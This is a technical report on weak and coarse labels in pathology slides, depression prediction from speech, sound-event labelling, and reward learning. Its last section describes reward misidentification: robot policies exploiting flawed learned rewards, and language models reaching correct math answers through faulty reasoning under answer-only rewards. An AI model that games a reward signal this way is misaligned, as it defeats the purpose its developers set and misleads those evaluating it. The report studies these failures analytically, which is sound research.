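Passing these tests is weak evidence that a model follows the multiple-instance rule. Raff and Holt also tested seven older methods based on support vector machines. SIL ignores the rule by design, yet it passed the first test with an AUC of 0.998. MICA, which has no mechanism to enforce the rule, scored 1.000. Raff and Holt accept this limitation and recommend the tests only for finding faulty models. Guaranteeing that a model follows the rule requires examining how it combines its instances.

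A failure proves that a design can learn from absence when that helps it fit the training data, but not that a particular pathology model has done so. In the first test, the easy signal predicted the label perfectly in training and was perfectly reversed afterwards, and few hospitals will have data that extreme. If pen marks appeared on 70% of healthy slides and 30% of cancer slides, a network would probably use both the marks and the tumours, and would lose only part of its accuracy when the marks disappeared.

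The reversal does happen in computer security, where attackers cause it. In a "good word" attack, an attacker adds harmless content to a malicious file until the detector classifies the file as safe. Raff and Holt note that such attacks have worked against antivirus software in use. A detector that takes the maximum score over the parts of a file would be immune to this attack, because adding harmless parts cannot lower the maximum.

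The evidence from medical images is less clear. *A Vector Symbolic Approach to Multiple Instance Learning* (Dhrubo, Alam and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up whose authors include Raff and Holt, compared a new model designed to respect the rule with DSMIL, an unconstrained one. DSMIL had the higher AUC on four of six image collections. On CAMELYON16, a set of lymph-node slides, DSMIL scored 0.894, the new model 0.856 and CausalMIL 0.740. On brain scans, DSMIL scored 0.984 and the new model 0.870. The new model did better on lung and prostate tissue.

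Dhrubo and colleagues attribute the higher scores of unconstrained models partly to cheating, and expect these models to do worse outside the laboratory. That is possible, but they did not test it on slides from new hospitals. An unconstrained network may also score higher legitimately, for example by combining several weak signs of disease. The large gap between CausalMIL and the new model, both designed to follow the rule, suggests that much of the difference between models comes from other parts of their design.

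A hospital could check its own model more directly by adding patches from healthy slides to a slide with a confirmed tumour and seeing whether the score falls. The correct label stays positive, so this requires no new annotation. A large fall would show that the model treats something in the healthy patches as evidence against cancer.

### Correct slides and wrong patches

A network can label bags correctly and still label the individual instances poorly. In *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?* (2024), Jang and Kwon offered a theoretical explanation of Raff and Holt's results. They proved, under their assumptions, that a network can learn instance labels if the instances in a bag are independent and the network scores each one from its own features before combining the scores. Networks that pool features first have no such guarantee.

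Attention pooling belongs to the second group. It multiplies each instance's features by a weight that depends on the whole bag, so the weighted features carry information about the other instances before the network makes its prediction. Conjunctive pooling instead scores each instance first, then applies the weights to the scores. Jang and Kwon compared the methods on artificial bags of handwritten digits.

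| Method | AUC for bags | AUC for instances |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 0.952 | 0.732 |
| TransMIL | 0.962 | 0.537 |
| Conjunctive pooling | 0.946 | 0.952 |

TransMIL had the best result for bags but was barely better than guessing for instances. A pathologist who used such a model to locate a tumour could look at the wrong part of a slide that the model had labelled correctly.

However, conjunctive pooling does not enforce the multiple-instance rule. Its weights add up to 1, so if a tumour patch with a score of 5 gets a weight of 0.2 and a healthy patch with a score of −5 gets 0.8, the slide's score is −3 even though it contains a tumour. Jang and Kwon's guarantee covers whether a network can learn the instance labels, not whether one positive instance always decides the bag, so conjunctive pooling could still fail Raff and Holt's first test.

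### Stains and hospitals

Laboratories dye tissue to make cells visible, and the colours vary between laboratories. If one hospital treats more cancer patients than another, colour becomes associated with the diagnosis. *CaMIL*, which proposes a causal method for slides, gives this as an example of how learning from slide-level labels can lead to wrong diagnoses.

Attention pooling has become a standard method for slides, and its weights are often used to judge which patches mattered. According to *From Correlation to Causation* (2025), attention-based models can give high weights to stains or artefacts outside the tumour, and they get worse when the source of the slides changes. The paper, a revised version of *Attention Is Not What You Need* (Liu, Zhang and Zhang, 2024), recommends returning to max pooling. It argues that, under mild assumptions, max pooling makes a network focus on causes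 of the label and ignore factors related to bias.

A network can follow the multiple-instance rule and still learn a spurious correlation. Suppose all the cancer slides come from a hospital with a purple stain and all the healthy ones from a hospital with a pink stain. A network that scores purple patches as positive and takes the maximum score will label every training slide correctly. It also follows the rule, because the rule excludes only evidence from absence and purple is present in the positive bags. Raff and Holt's first test would not detect the problem, because its easy signal appears only in negative training bags.

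Healthy slides from the purple hospital would help, especially with the maximum. If such a slide has 10,000 purple patches, the network must give every one of them a low score. This could be partly why the maximum resists staining bias, but it works only if the training set contains such slides. A summer outbreak has the same effect in the flu example.

Labelling individual patches does not solve the problem. *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (2024) examined foundation models, which are large networks trained on many images for use in other tasks. It used patches from CAMELYON16 that were individually labelled "tumour" or "normal", and varied how closely these labels correlated with the hospital that supplied the slide. The features the models produced varied mainly by hospital, and the paper suggests that a classifier built on them may easily rely on staining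 or tissue thickness instead of changes in the cells. Patch labels would expose the pen-mark rule, since they show which patches contain a tumour. But if every tumour patch is purple and every normal one is pink, the purple rule fits the patch labels as well as it fits the slide labels.

Some researchers try to remove information about the stain from the network. *Shortcut Learning in Glomerular AI* (2026) studied 9,674 kidney biopsy patches from several centres, dyed with different stains. Its network has two outputs, one for the disease and one that shows how much information the network holds about the stain. Training pushes the second output towards maximum uncertainty, which requires no stain labels. The paper reports that this helped, while adversarial penalties on features that reveal the stain did harm. Either method would also remove useful information if the stain and the disease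 were truly linked, for instance because doctors order a particular stain when they suspect a particular lesion.

### The cost of building in the rule

Taking the maximum builds expert knowledge into the network's structure, so it applies to every slide, including future ones. Hope and Shahaf's rough bounds on proportions also came from experts, but training could check them only on the bags in the training set. With the maximum, the network cannot learn that a healthy patch offsets a tumour in another patch, however misleading the training data is.

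The same rigidity causes errors when the rule is false. In Raff and Holt's second test, a bag is positive only if it contains both kinds of instance. Each kind also occurs alone in negative bags, so a network that takes the maximum has to score both kinds below zero and then cannot recognise a positive bag. mi-Net still fit the training data, apparently by exploiting small variations in the values. Its AUC was 0.999 on the training data and 0.000 on the test data. Removing the forbidden instance from the test data did not change this result, so the cause was the wrong rule and not a reliance on absence. CausalMIL scored 0.745 on the training data and 0.500 on the test data.

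Jang and Kwon found a similar drawback on bags of digits in which the instances depended on each other. They measured macro-F1, which accounts for missed cases and false alarms in every class and is 1 for a perfect model. mi-Net scored 0.33 and CausalMIL 0.23, while attention pooling scored 0.77. *Synthetic Data Reveals Generalization Gaps in Correlated Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) has since added artificial tests for labels that depend on relations between instances, which Raff and Holt did not examine.

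Some medical labels break the standard rule. Obeid and colleagues describe the tumour-stroma ratio, which compares the amount of tumour with the amount of supporting tissue. An extra patch of supporting tissue should lower that ratio, so a network that cannot count the patch as evidence has the wrong design for this label. The rule is much easier to defend when the label records whether a slide contains any cancer at all.

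Scoring a slide by its highest-scoring patch makes the result sensitive to single mistakes. Suppose a network wrongly gives a high score to one healthy patch in 10,000, and makes these errors independently. On a healthy slide with 10,000 patches, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.9999^{10{,}000}$, or about 63%. To bring this down to 1%, the error rate would have to fall to about one patch in a million. Using the maximum also makes training slow, because the network learns from only the highest-scoring patch on each slide.

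*Navigating the MIL Trade-Off* examines a compromise called log-sum-exp pooling, which doesn't use attention. In its usual averaged form, the score of a bag with instance scores $s_1,\dots,s_m$ is

$$\frac1\beta\,\ln\Big(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}e^{\beta s_i}\Big)$$

A $\beta$ close to 0 gives nearly the average of the scores, and a very large $\beta$ gives nearly the maximum. If one patch in 10,000 scores 5 and the rest score −5, the slide's score is −3.8 with $\beta=1$ and 3.2 with $\beta=5$. At $\beta=5$, the healthy patches lower the score from 5 to 3.2, but they cannot lower it further, however negative their own scores become, because each term in the sum is at least zero. The rule thus becomes a soft limit, and more than one patch can contribute to training.

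Dhrubo and colleagues tried to keep the strict rule but allow more complicated positives. Their model learns a set of "concepts", each of which describes a type of patch. It finds the best match for each concept anywhere on the slide, then uses the weakest of these matches as the slide's score. An extra patch cannot lower any of the best matches, so it cannot lower the score, yet the model can still require two kinds of patch to be present. The model passed all three of Raff and Holt's tests, with AUCs of 0.987, 0.873 and 0.915. However, the paper's pseudocode instead finds the best concept for each patch and takes the lowest value over all patches, in which case one added healthy patch could turn a positive slide negative. Whether an extra patch can lower the score therefore depends on which version the program runs.

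## One label for a long stretch of time: questionnaires and sound clips

A network that grades a pathology slide receives every patch of it, but programs that estimate depression from speech usually receive only a small part of the period their label covers. The PHQ-8 questionnaire asks how often a person has had each of eight symptoms over the past two weeks (Li, He and Wu, *LongCounsel-8*, 2026). Each answer scores from 0 to 3, and a total of 10 or more is the usual cut-off for at least moderate depression. DAIC-WOZ, a research collection, pairs each participant's total with a single interview, so the two weeks form the bag and the model receives one conversation from them.

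Such a model can succeed because the interview shows how the person has felt lately or what the person is generally like. Only the first helps a clinician who wants to know whether a treatment is working.

### Stable traits and changing states

A preprint from August 2026, Zhang's *The Label Defines the Timescale*, puts both into one formula. The level of person $i$ at time $t$ is

$$Z_i(t)=\sqrt{\alpha}\,M_i+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,X_i(t)$$

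Here $M_i$ is a trait, which stays the same, and $X_i(t)$ is a state, which varies over time. Both are Gaussian with variance 1, so $\alpha$ is the share of the variance that comes from stable differences between people. The label is either the average of $Z_i(t)$ over a period of length $T$ or the fraction of that period in which $Z_i(t)$ exceeds a threshold. The fraction is closer to a question about how often a symptom occurred.

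Good and bad days partly cancel in an average, but the trait does not. If $\tau$ is the state's correlation time, meaning roughly how long a mood lasts, the variance of an average over a long period is about

$$\alpha+\frac{2(1-\alpha)\tau}{T}$$

Suppose the trait carries half the variance, and the correlation between a person's states at two moments falls by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7, for each day between them. Over two weeks, the exact calculation gives a variance of 0.5 from the trait and 0.066 from the state. A model given only each person's trait would explain 88% of the variance in scores between people, but none of the changes within any one person, because its prediction for that person would never change.

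A recording reveals the trait only indirectly. Even if a program could measure $Z_i(t)$ perfectly at one moment in the middle of the two weeks, its best prediction would explain 58% of the variance between people's scores, but only 15% of the variance in a person's departures from their own norm.

A feature that differs between people but stays constant within each person can help predict scores across people. If the women in a sample had higher depression scores on average, a high-pitched voice would predict depression, but a woman's voice would be just as high after she recovered. This is Robinson's problem, with people in place of states and each person's days in place of a state's residents.

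### More segments from the same occasion

Researchers can record each person on several occasions, or cut one recording into several segments. Zhang calculates how much of the trait each option can reveal. With $D$ occasions, $M$ segments from each, and measurement noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each segment, the average of all segments explains this share of the trait differences:

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\dfrac{1-\alpha}{D}+\dfrac{\sigma^2}{DM}}$$

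Without noise, the last term disappears. If the trait accounts for half the variance, one occasion explains at most 50% of the trait differences. Four occasions explain $0.5/(0.5+0.125)$, or 80%, if they are far enough apart for the states to be independent. More segments from the same occasion add nothing, because the person's passing mood is the same in all of them.

More segments do help when measurements are noisy. With a noise variance of 0.5, one segment explains 33% of the trait differences and ten segments from the same occasion explain 48%. Ten segments from ten separate occasions explain 83%.

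Researchers can find $\alpha$ by recording the same people twice, far enough apart for their states to be unrelated, and calculating how strongly the two measurements vary together. They cannot do this with a dataset that has only one interview per person, so a high score on that dataset does not show whether a model has learned traits or states.

Zhang also calculated how well recordings could explain the state alone, with the trait share set to zero. The label was the share of time above a threshold, over a period 20 times the correlation time. The best possible predictor explained 9.7% of the variance in the label with 64 noisy segments from a single moment, and 80.8% with 64 segments spread evenly over the period. In another example, one snapshot explained 11.9% of the variance with no trait and 35.5% with a trait share of 35%, so a benchmark score could triple without any better information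 about how people change.

This evidence is theoretical. Zhang's simulations confirm the formulas, but on artificial data from the same Gaussian model, and the predictor is given the exact model. Real depression may begin abruptly or last for months, and the results depend heavily on how quickly the state changes. If the state's correlation time were 30 days instead of one, a perfect measurement in the middle of the two weeks would explain 92% of a person's departures from their norm instead of 15%.

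### Voices and counselling sessions

Yeh, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity*, analyzed recordings of people who had responded to the attack on the World Trade Center. For up to 90 days, 219 of them recorded daily video diaries and rated their post-traumatic stress symptoms on the same day. The researchers measured pitch, pitch range, loudness and word length, and averaged each over many words. These averages were stable, with correlations of at least 0.975 between separate sets of recordings from the same people. But a person's daily departures from their own average barely correlated with that day's symptoms (at most 0.04 in either direction).

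So a measurement can distinguish speakers very reliably yet be nearly useless for tracking how each one feels. But these features also predicted little across people. The largest correlation with average symptoms was 0.15, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The study therefore supports only part of Zhang's argument, and four simple features cannot settle what a model could learn from a person's words. Some of the features' stability may also come from the equipment, since participants used their own devices. Yeh and colleagues warn that a model that seems to learn how someone says a word may be learning which microphone they use.

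When few people's labels change, a model can look accurate just by recognising the person. *Disentangling Depression from Cognitive Decline in Elderly Speech Using Concurrent Clinical Assessments* (2026) describes yearly assessments of elderly Koreans with mild cognitive impairment. Only 18 of 89 people crossed the cut-off for depression, for a total of 21 changes. About 120 of the 209 assessments were repeat assessments, where a change was possible, so a program that recognised each voice and repeated the person's previous status would be right about 82% of the time.

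Li, He and Wu tested whether existing methods could track change across simulated counselling sessions. They had language models write 7,749 series of five sessions, with each session expressing a preset PHQ-8 score. On one of their three data sets, the best method's average error was 2.6 points per session, compared with 3.9 for always guessing the median. But none of the five methods estimated changes between sessions better than assuming no change, and they detected at most 40% of clients' crossings of the cut-off.

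Stable traits probably do not explain this failure, because knowing which client was speaking did not help predict the score. A more likely cause is that an estimated change, being the difference between two estimates, contains the errors of both. Including earlier sessions in the input reduced the error mainly by shrinking the estimated changes, so the methods missed more real improvements. It is unclear how far this applies to real clients, whose symptoms do not follow a script.

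### Ten-second labels for one-second sounds

With sound clips, the program receives audio from the whole period, but the label does not indicate when the sound occurred. AudioSet contains about two million ten-second excerpts from video soundtracks, with labels such as "speech" or "snake" from a list of 527. *The Benefit Of Temporally-Strong Labels In Audio Event Classification* (Hershey, Ellis and colleagues, 2021) trained networks on random 0.96-second frames from these clips and gave each frame the labels of its whole clip. If a dog barks for one second of a clip, about nine in ten of the clip's frames contain little or no barking but are still labelled "bark". The network can reduce its training error by associating that label with other sounds in those frames, such as traffic or children's voices.

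Short sounds are common. *Sound event detection with audio-text models and heterogeneous temporal annotations* (2025) found that 33 of 50 frequent classes had an average duration under two seconds.

Hershey and colleagues asked annotators to mark when each sound started and stopped, to a precision of about 0.1 seconds. The annotators relabelled about 67,000 training clips, or 4% of the 1.8 million then available, and about 14,000 test clips. The new labels were also more complete and more specific than the old ones, because annotators marked every sound they heard and chose the most specific label, such as "hiss" instead of "snake". To separate the effect of timing from these other changes, Hershey and colleagues made a version in which each new label covered the whole ten-second clip, as the old labels had.

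They evaluated performance with $d'$, which measures how far apart a network's scores for positive and negative examples are. A $d'$ of 1.13 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.79, and 1.39 to about 0.84.

| Training labels | $d'$ on precisely timed test labels | $d'$ on ten-second test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Old labels, 67,000 clips | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| New labels spread over ten seconds, 67,000 clips | 0.88 | 0.82 |
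| New labels with timing, 67,000 clips | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Old labels, 1.8 million clips | 1.13 | 1.17 |
| Old labels, then a mixture with spread labels | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| Old labels, then a mixture with timed labels | 1.39 | 1.28 |

The small, precisely labelled set could not replace the large one, but adding it raised $d'$ on the timed test by 0.26. Hershey and colleagues attribute 0.11 of the increase to timing and 0.15 to the other changes in the labels. The gains were already levelling off as the number of precisely labelled clips approached 67,000.

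### Which errors precise timing removed

The timed test penalises a network that recognises the setting instead of the sound. Some of its negative examples are frames from just before or after a sound in the same clip, where the microphone and background are usually the same. Others come from clips that an earlier classifier scored highly for a sound that annotators confirmed was absent. A network that associates parks with barking would score badly on both kinds.

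Timing probably reduced such errors, since it was the only difference between the spread and timed versions of the new labels. But Hershey and colleagues do not report results separately for the two kinds of negative example, so the share of the gain that came from background sounds is unknown. Timing also improved $d'$ on the ten-second test from 1.21 to 1.28. Scores on that test do not depend on when a sound occurred, so the network must also have become better at recognising whether it occurred.

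Another measure, how highly a network ranks a clip's correct labels, rose from 0.43 to 0.47 on the timed test but fell from 0.53 to 0.42 on the ten-second test. It fell at least partly because the old and new annotators used the labels differently. For example, "male speech" became more than ten times as common in the new labels, and plain "speech" became less than a tenth as common.

Precisely timed labels cannot separate sounds that always occur together, just as patch labels could not separate tumours from a purple stain that always came with them. If every siren in the training data came with the roar of an engine, the network would need examples of one sound without the other to tell them apart.

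A cheaper option is to cut recordings into short segments and ask annotators whether the sound is present in each. Martinsson, Mogren and colleagues (2025), in *The Accuracy Cost of Weakness*, calculated how accurate such labels can be. They considered an event of length $d_e$, segments of length $d_q$, and an annotator who notices the event only if the segment contains at least a fraction $\gamma$ of it. Among segments that overlap the event, the expected share of time with the correct label is

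$$\frac{d_e\,(2\gamma d_q-2\gamma^2d_e+d_q)}{d_q\,(d_e+d_q)}$$

as long as $d_q\ge\gamma d_e$. For a one-second bark and an annotator who must hear half of it, ten-second segments give 18% and one-second segments give 75%. The best length, 0.81 seconds, gives 76%. With segments of 0.4 seconds the accuracy falls to 29%, because no segment contains enough of the bark for the annotator to notice it. Shorter segments therefore help only up to a point, whereas annotators who mark the start and end themselves do not face this limit.

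### Later work with precise sound labels

Schmid, Morocutti and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Pre-Training of Audio Transformers for Sound Event Detection*, added a step to the pre-training of five large audio networks, training them on the precise AudioSet labels. In all 20 comparisons on household and office sounds, the networks with this extra step located events best. The step gave no consistent gain on piano notes, which the labels do not distinguish.

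The extra step also trained each network to imitate the combined predictions of 15 others, so better labels were not the only cause. On AudioSet's own timed test, the networks scored 45.4 to 46.5 with the imitation and 40.7 to 44.1 without it. Skipping the training on two million coarse labels lowered scores by at most 1.4 points. Hershey and colleagues' network had depended on those labels much more. Most of the newer networks had already learned from unlabelled audio, which may have made the coarse labels less important.

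Precise labels also make a different training criterion possible. Most detectors judge each short frame separately and join the positive frames into events afterwards. Schmid, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Event Detection with Boundary-Aware Optimization and Inference*, instead trained networks to predict when events start and end. If $s_t$ is the probability that an absent sound starts at frame $t$, and $q_t$ the probability that a sound already present stops, the probability that it is present is

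$$P_t=s_t(1-P_{t-1})+(1-q_t)P_{t-1}$$

The network can then learn from its errors on starts and stops as well as on single frames. Together with a new way of proposing whole events, this raised the best reported score on AudioSet's timed test from 46.5 to 49.6. *FlexSED* (2025) also trains on the 2021 labels, to find sounds that a user names in words, and *AudioFM* (2026) uses them to test whether a general audio network retains information about timing.

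### Timestamps that are a little off

Annotators can often record roughly when something happened, even if not exactly. In the smoking studies that Adams and Marlin wanted to improve on, each button press gave an approximate time for a puff. Adams and Marlin's method treats the true times as unknown and learns them together with the classifier.

The instances are single breaths. If breath $i$ starts at time $t_i$ and causes a press at time $z$, the method assumes that $z$ has a Gaussian distribution with mean $t_i+\beta$ and variance $\sigma^2$, where $\beta$ is the observer's average delay. It also allows for missed puffs and false presses. It efficiently sums the probabilities of all matches between breaths and presses that keep them in order, without listing them individually. It then adjusts the classifier and the timing model to maximize the probability of the recorded presses.

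Suppose breaths begin at 8 and 11 seconds, exactly one of them is a puff, and the observer presses the button at 10 seconds. If the typical timing error is one second and there is no average delay, timing alone makes the later breath about 4.5 times as likely as the earlier one to be the puff, so a label based only on the timestamp would go to the later breath. But if the classifier currently gives the earlier breath a 90% chance of being a puff and the later one 10%, combining this with the timing gives the earlier breath a 95% probability. The classifier then learns from both breaths in proportion to these combined probabilities.

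On real data with 305 puffs among about 7,900 breaths, the method did significantly better than treating the timestamps as exact or using multiple-instance learning. It also slightly outperformed a similar classifier trained on labels that researchers had aligned by hand. Adams and Marlin suggest that the method may have corrected mistakes in the alignment, or that it handled puffs that look like ordinary breaths better. But they used the hand-aligned labels to choose the settings of every method, so their comparison still needed the precise labels that the method is meant to replace.

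The timing model can also leave the problem underdetermined. If the breath after each puff is unusual too, a classifier that detects those breaths instead may fit the presses nearly as well, with a different value of $\beta$. Adams and Marlin use a prior that favours delays near zero, which helps only if observers press the button promptly.

### Finer labels, finer inputs and more occasions

More precisely timed labels helped with sounds and puffs because the recordings already contained the events. When a questionnaire covers two weeks and the only recording is one interview, most of that period is unrecorded, and annotating the interview second by second would not recover it. The table shows results from Zhang's model for a person whose states have a correlation time of one day, assuming no measurement noise.

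| Period the label averages | Recordings | Share of the person's own changes that they can explain |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | One moment in the middle | 15% |
| Two weeks | One moment on each of the 14 days | 92% |
| One day | One moment in the middle | 84% |

Recording every day covers more of the two weeks. If the questionnaire asks about a single day instead, one recording can represent that period fairly well. A clinic that needs the two-week score should record more often, while one that wants to follow daily moods also needs daily labels. Yeh and colleagues had both recordings and ratings for individual days and still found almost no link between them, so matching the periods helps little if the features do not reflect the symptoms.

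*Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* (2026) describes an earlier method that improved depression detection by cutting each recording into 128 slices. Slicing can reduce noise or make brief signs easier to find. But if every slice inherits the same questionnaire score, the number of training examples grows 128-fold, with no additional questionnaire scores or recording occasions. If a researcher then assigns slices to training and test sets at random, the same voices and microphones appear in both, and the network can score well by recognising them. To prevent this, all of a speaker's slices have to go in the same set.

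If the complete record is available, finer labels can address the problem without new recordings. For example, each reasoning step in a language model's answer can be labeled separately.

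## One judgement for a whole sequence: reward models and step-by-step reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a wrong rule produces wrong behaviour as well as the wrong forecasts and labels seen in the earlier cases. A program tries out actions and adjusts its *policy*, the way it chooses them, to earn a higher score, called the *reward*. For many tasks nobody can write down a formula for the reward, so developers learn one from people's judgements, usually of a whole sequence of actions at once.

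### Comparisons of whole sequences

Comparing two attempts is often easier than scoring either one. Someone watches two sequences, such as two attempts by a robot to feed a patient, and picks the better one. Each sequence is a bag whose instances are its moments, and the only label is the choice between the two bags. Developers use many such choices to train a *reward model*, usually a neural network, that scores single moments.

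Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, connect the scores with the choices through the standard Bradley–Terry model. The probability that someone prefers sequence $B$ to sequence $A$ is

$$P(B\succ A)=\frac{e^{R(B)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}},\qquad R=\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)$$

where $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the score for taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and $R$ adds up the scores over a sequence. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. As in proportion matching, only totals count.

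A robot is meant to bring a spoon to a patient's mouth. The spoon's position, in units of 10 cm, is 0 at the mouth, negative in front of the face and positive beyond the mouth. One reward model scores each moment by the negative of the spoon's distance to the mouth, which is what matters to the patient. Another uses the position itself as the score, so it rewards moving forward.

| Sequence | Positions | Total reward for closeness | Total reward for moving forward |
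|---|---|---|---|
| A (training) | −3, −2, −1 | −6 | −6 |
| B (training) | −3, −1, 0 | −4 | −4 |
| C (new) | 1, 2, 3 | −6 | 6 |

Both models give a probability of 0.88 that someone prefers B to A, so this comparison cannot distinguish them, and nor can any other comparison between sequences in which the spoon stays in front of the face. The models disagree only when the spoon passes the mouth, as in C, where the second model gives its highest total to pushing the spoon behind the patient's head.

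### Accurate reward models and failed policies

Tien and colleagues found this mistake in a simulated feeding robot. Their two other simulated tasks were reaching a target with a two-jointed arm (Reacher) and using a robot to scratch an itch on a person's arm. They generated the comparisons automatically from a known reward formula, so they could later check each policy against it.

An expert policy generated the sequences, with varying amounts of random action mixed in. Comparing every pair among 40, 120 or 324 sequences gave 780, 7,140 or 52,326 comparisons. Tien and colleagues tested each reward model on 1,770 comparisons between sequences it had not seen, then trained a policy on the learned reward for a million steps. The table shows the results for the largest data set, alongside those for a policy trained on the true reward.

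| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the policy that did badly than for the one that did well, so a failure to optimize does not explain these results. In the feeding task, the learned reward totalled 277 for the bad policy and 124 for the good one, while their true rewards were −27 and 129.

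The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast instead of reaching for the target. Its reward model had 13 inputs. Five of them affect the true reward: three coordinates for the gap between fingertip and target, and two for the force at the joints. The other eight, such as joint angles and speeds, are distractors, which this report calls unrelated indicators. High speed happened to correlate slightly with high reward in the training sequences, so the reward model gave it a small positive weight. Performance got steadily worse as Tien and colleagues left in more of the distractors, and improved greatly when they removed them all.

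Removing distractors did not help the feeding robot, because its main mistake involved a relevant input. The true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth, but in nearly all training sequences the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to reward the signed difference, as in the example above. An expert who crossed out the irrelevant inputs would have missed this error.

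A reward model can also lack an input it needs. In another set of feeding runs, Tien and colleagues hid the food's location from the reward model. The robot then brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model had this information. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so only learning the reward required the missing information.

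### Why optimization exposes the error

Held-out comparisons, like held-out weeks from the same winter, come from the same kinds of sequences as the training data, so they could not expose the wrong rule. But optimization searches for whatever behaviour gets the highest learned reward, including behaviour that appears in none of the comparisons.

An error in a reward model can be tiny on the training sequences and still dominate the reward during optimization. Suppose the model wrongly adds 0.01 for each unit of joint speed, and speeds in the training sequences never exceed 5. The error is then at most 0.05 per moment, which will rarely change a prediction. But if the policy can spin the arm at a speed of 1,000, the error is 10 per moment and can outweigh everything else.

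A reward model can therefore fit the training data better and still lead to a worse policy. Tien and colleagues measured how far the rewards learned by a larger and a smaller network were from the true reward, where 0 means equivalent. The larger network's reward was closer to the true one on the training sequences (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it in the situations that the trained policies reached (0.707 against 0.598). In tests with imperfect labels, some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons also led to worse policies than models with 98.5%.

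The health office had to wait for a summer outbreak to find out that its fuel forecast was wrong. Optimizing a policy against a reward model creates unusual conditions, so a wrong reward model tends to fail quickly. But the learned reward keeps rising while the policy gets worse, so someone still has to watch the robot or measure its success in another way to notice the failure.

### More data, penalties and new comparisons

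Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the feeding robot's success rate from 6% to 60%, but it raised Reacher's only from 4% to 10%, and the rate for itch scratching stayed near zero. For feeding, more of the same kind of data apparently included some sequences that contradicted the wrong rule, but not enough of them. More data even seemed to do harm when the simulated user sometimes made mistakes. But in Half Cheetah, a running task, the learned reward was roughly right with the two larger data sets. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed.

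All the reward models already had standard regularization, which penalises large weights and stops training when accuracy on separate data no longer improves. Tien and colleagues also tried to keep the policy close to the training data. They trained a second network to recognise unfamiliar situations and subtracted a penalty from the reward when the policy entered them. Performance got worse because the policy could also exploit errors in the second network.

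Data from the 2009 outbreak had repaired much of Google's flu model, but policies still performed poorly when Tien and colleagues added new comparisons. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten sequences from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the old ones, and continued training both the reward model and the policy. They describe this as a preliminary test, and the poor results may reflect their particular schedule more than the value of new comparisons in general.

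Itch scratching did improve when the reward model received a new input recording whether the robot had just made a proper scratching motion. The model already had the positions and forces needed to work this out, but it had not learned to combine them. As with taking the maximum over patches of a slide, adding expert knowledge helped when adding labels had not. The experiments used small networks and simulated tasks, with three runs per setting, so the success rates themselves should not be assumed to apply to other systems.

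### Correct answers with wrong steps

Language models often write out their reasoning before answering a mathematics problem. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, developers reward the model whenever its final answer matches a known one. This method needs no reward model, so there is none to exploit. The solution is a bag of steps with one label, which depends only on the final answer.

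*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of faulty reasoning that such a reward does not penalise. A model had to work out how many face masks someone uses in two days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. It correctly calculated six masks a day, but then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are two days in a day. It then multiplied six by two and got the correct answer of 12.

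Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, compared labels for outcomes with labels for steps on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Some of their models learned from final answers alone, and others imitated solutions written by people. At test time, each model generated 96 solutions per problem and picked one by majority vote or with a reward model. Some reward models were trained on whether the final answer was right, and others on human labels marking the first wrong step. The last column of the table gives the share of solutions with a correct answer in which people found at least one wrong step.

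| Training | Method of picking a solution | Wrong final answers | Wrong reasoning behind correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for final answers | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
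| Imitation of human solutions | Step-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Final-answer labels were nearly as good as full human solutions for getting answers right, and they required only a few characters per problem instead of several lines. They were worse at producing sound reasoning, though how much worse is uncertain because raters often disagreed. The 19.8% in the first row falls to 7.9% if both raters must find a mistake and rises to 31.7% if one is enough.

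Surprisingly, the outcome-trained reward model agreed with the human labels for steps more often (85%) than with the final-answer labels it had learned from (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that checking a step is easier for a network than computing the answer itself. When they used such a model for reward instead of the final-answer check, the share of correct answers with wrong reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

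In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected far more labels for harder problems. Annotators working for OpenAI labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first wrong step in each. If every step of a solution is right, a label for the whole solution therefore gives the same information as labels for its steps. If the solution is wrong, the step labels also show where it first went wrong. Similarly, in pathology, a positive label for a whole slide doesn't show which part of the tissue is diseased.

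Lightman and colleagues used the reward models only to choose among solutions that another model had generated. With the step-trained model, they solved 78.2% of a set of competition problems. On recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the step-trained model chose a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained model and 61.3% for a majority vote. These two reward models had learned from different solutions, so they also ran a smaller experiment in which both kinds of model learned from the same solutions, with their best step-trained model supplying all the step labels. Training on step labels again worked better than training on labels for whole solutions, at every size of data set.

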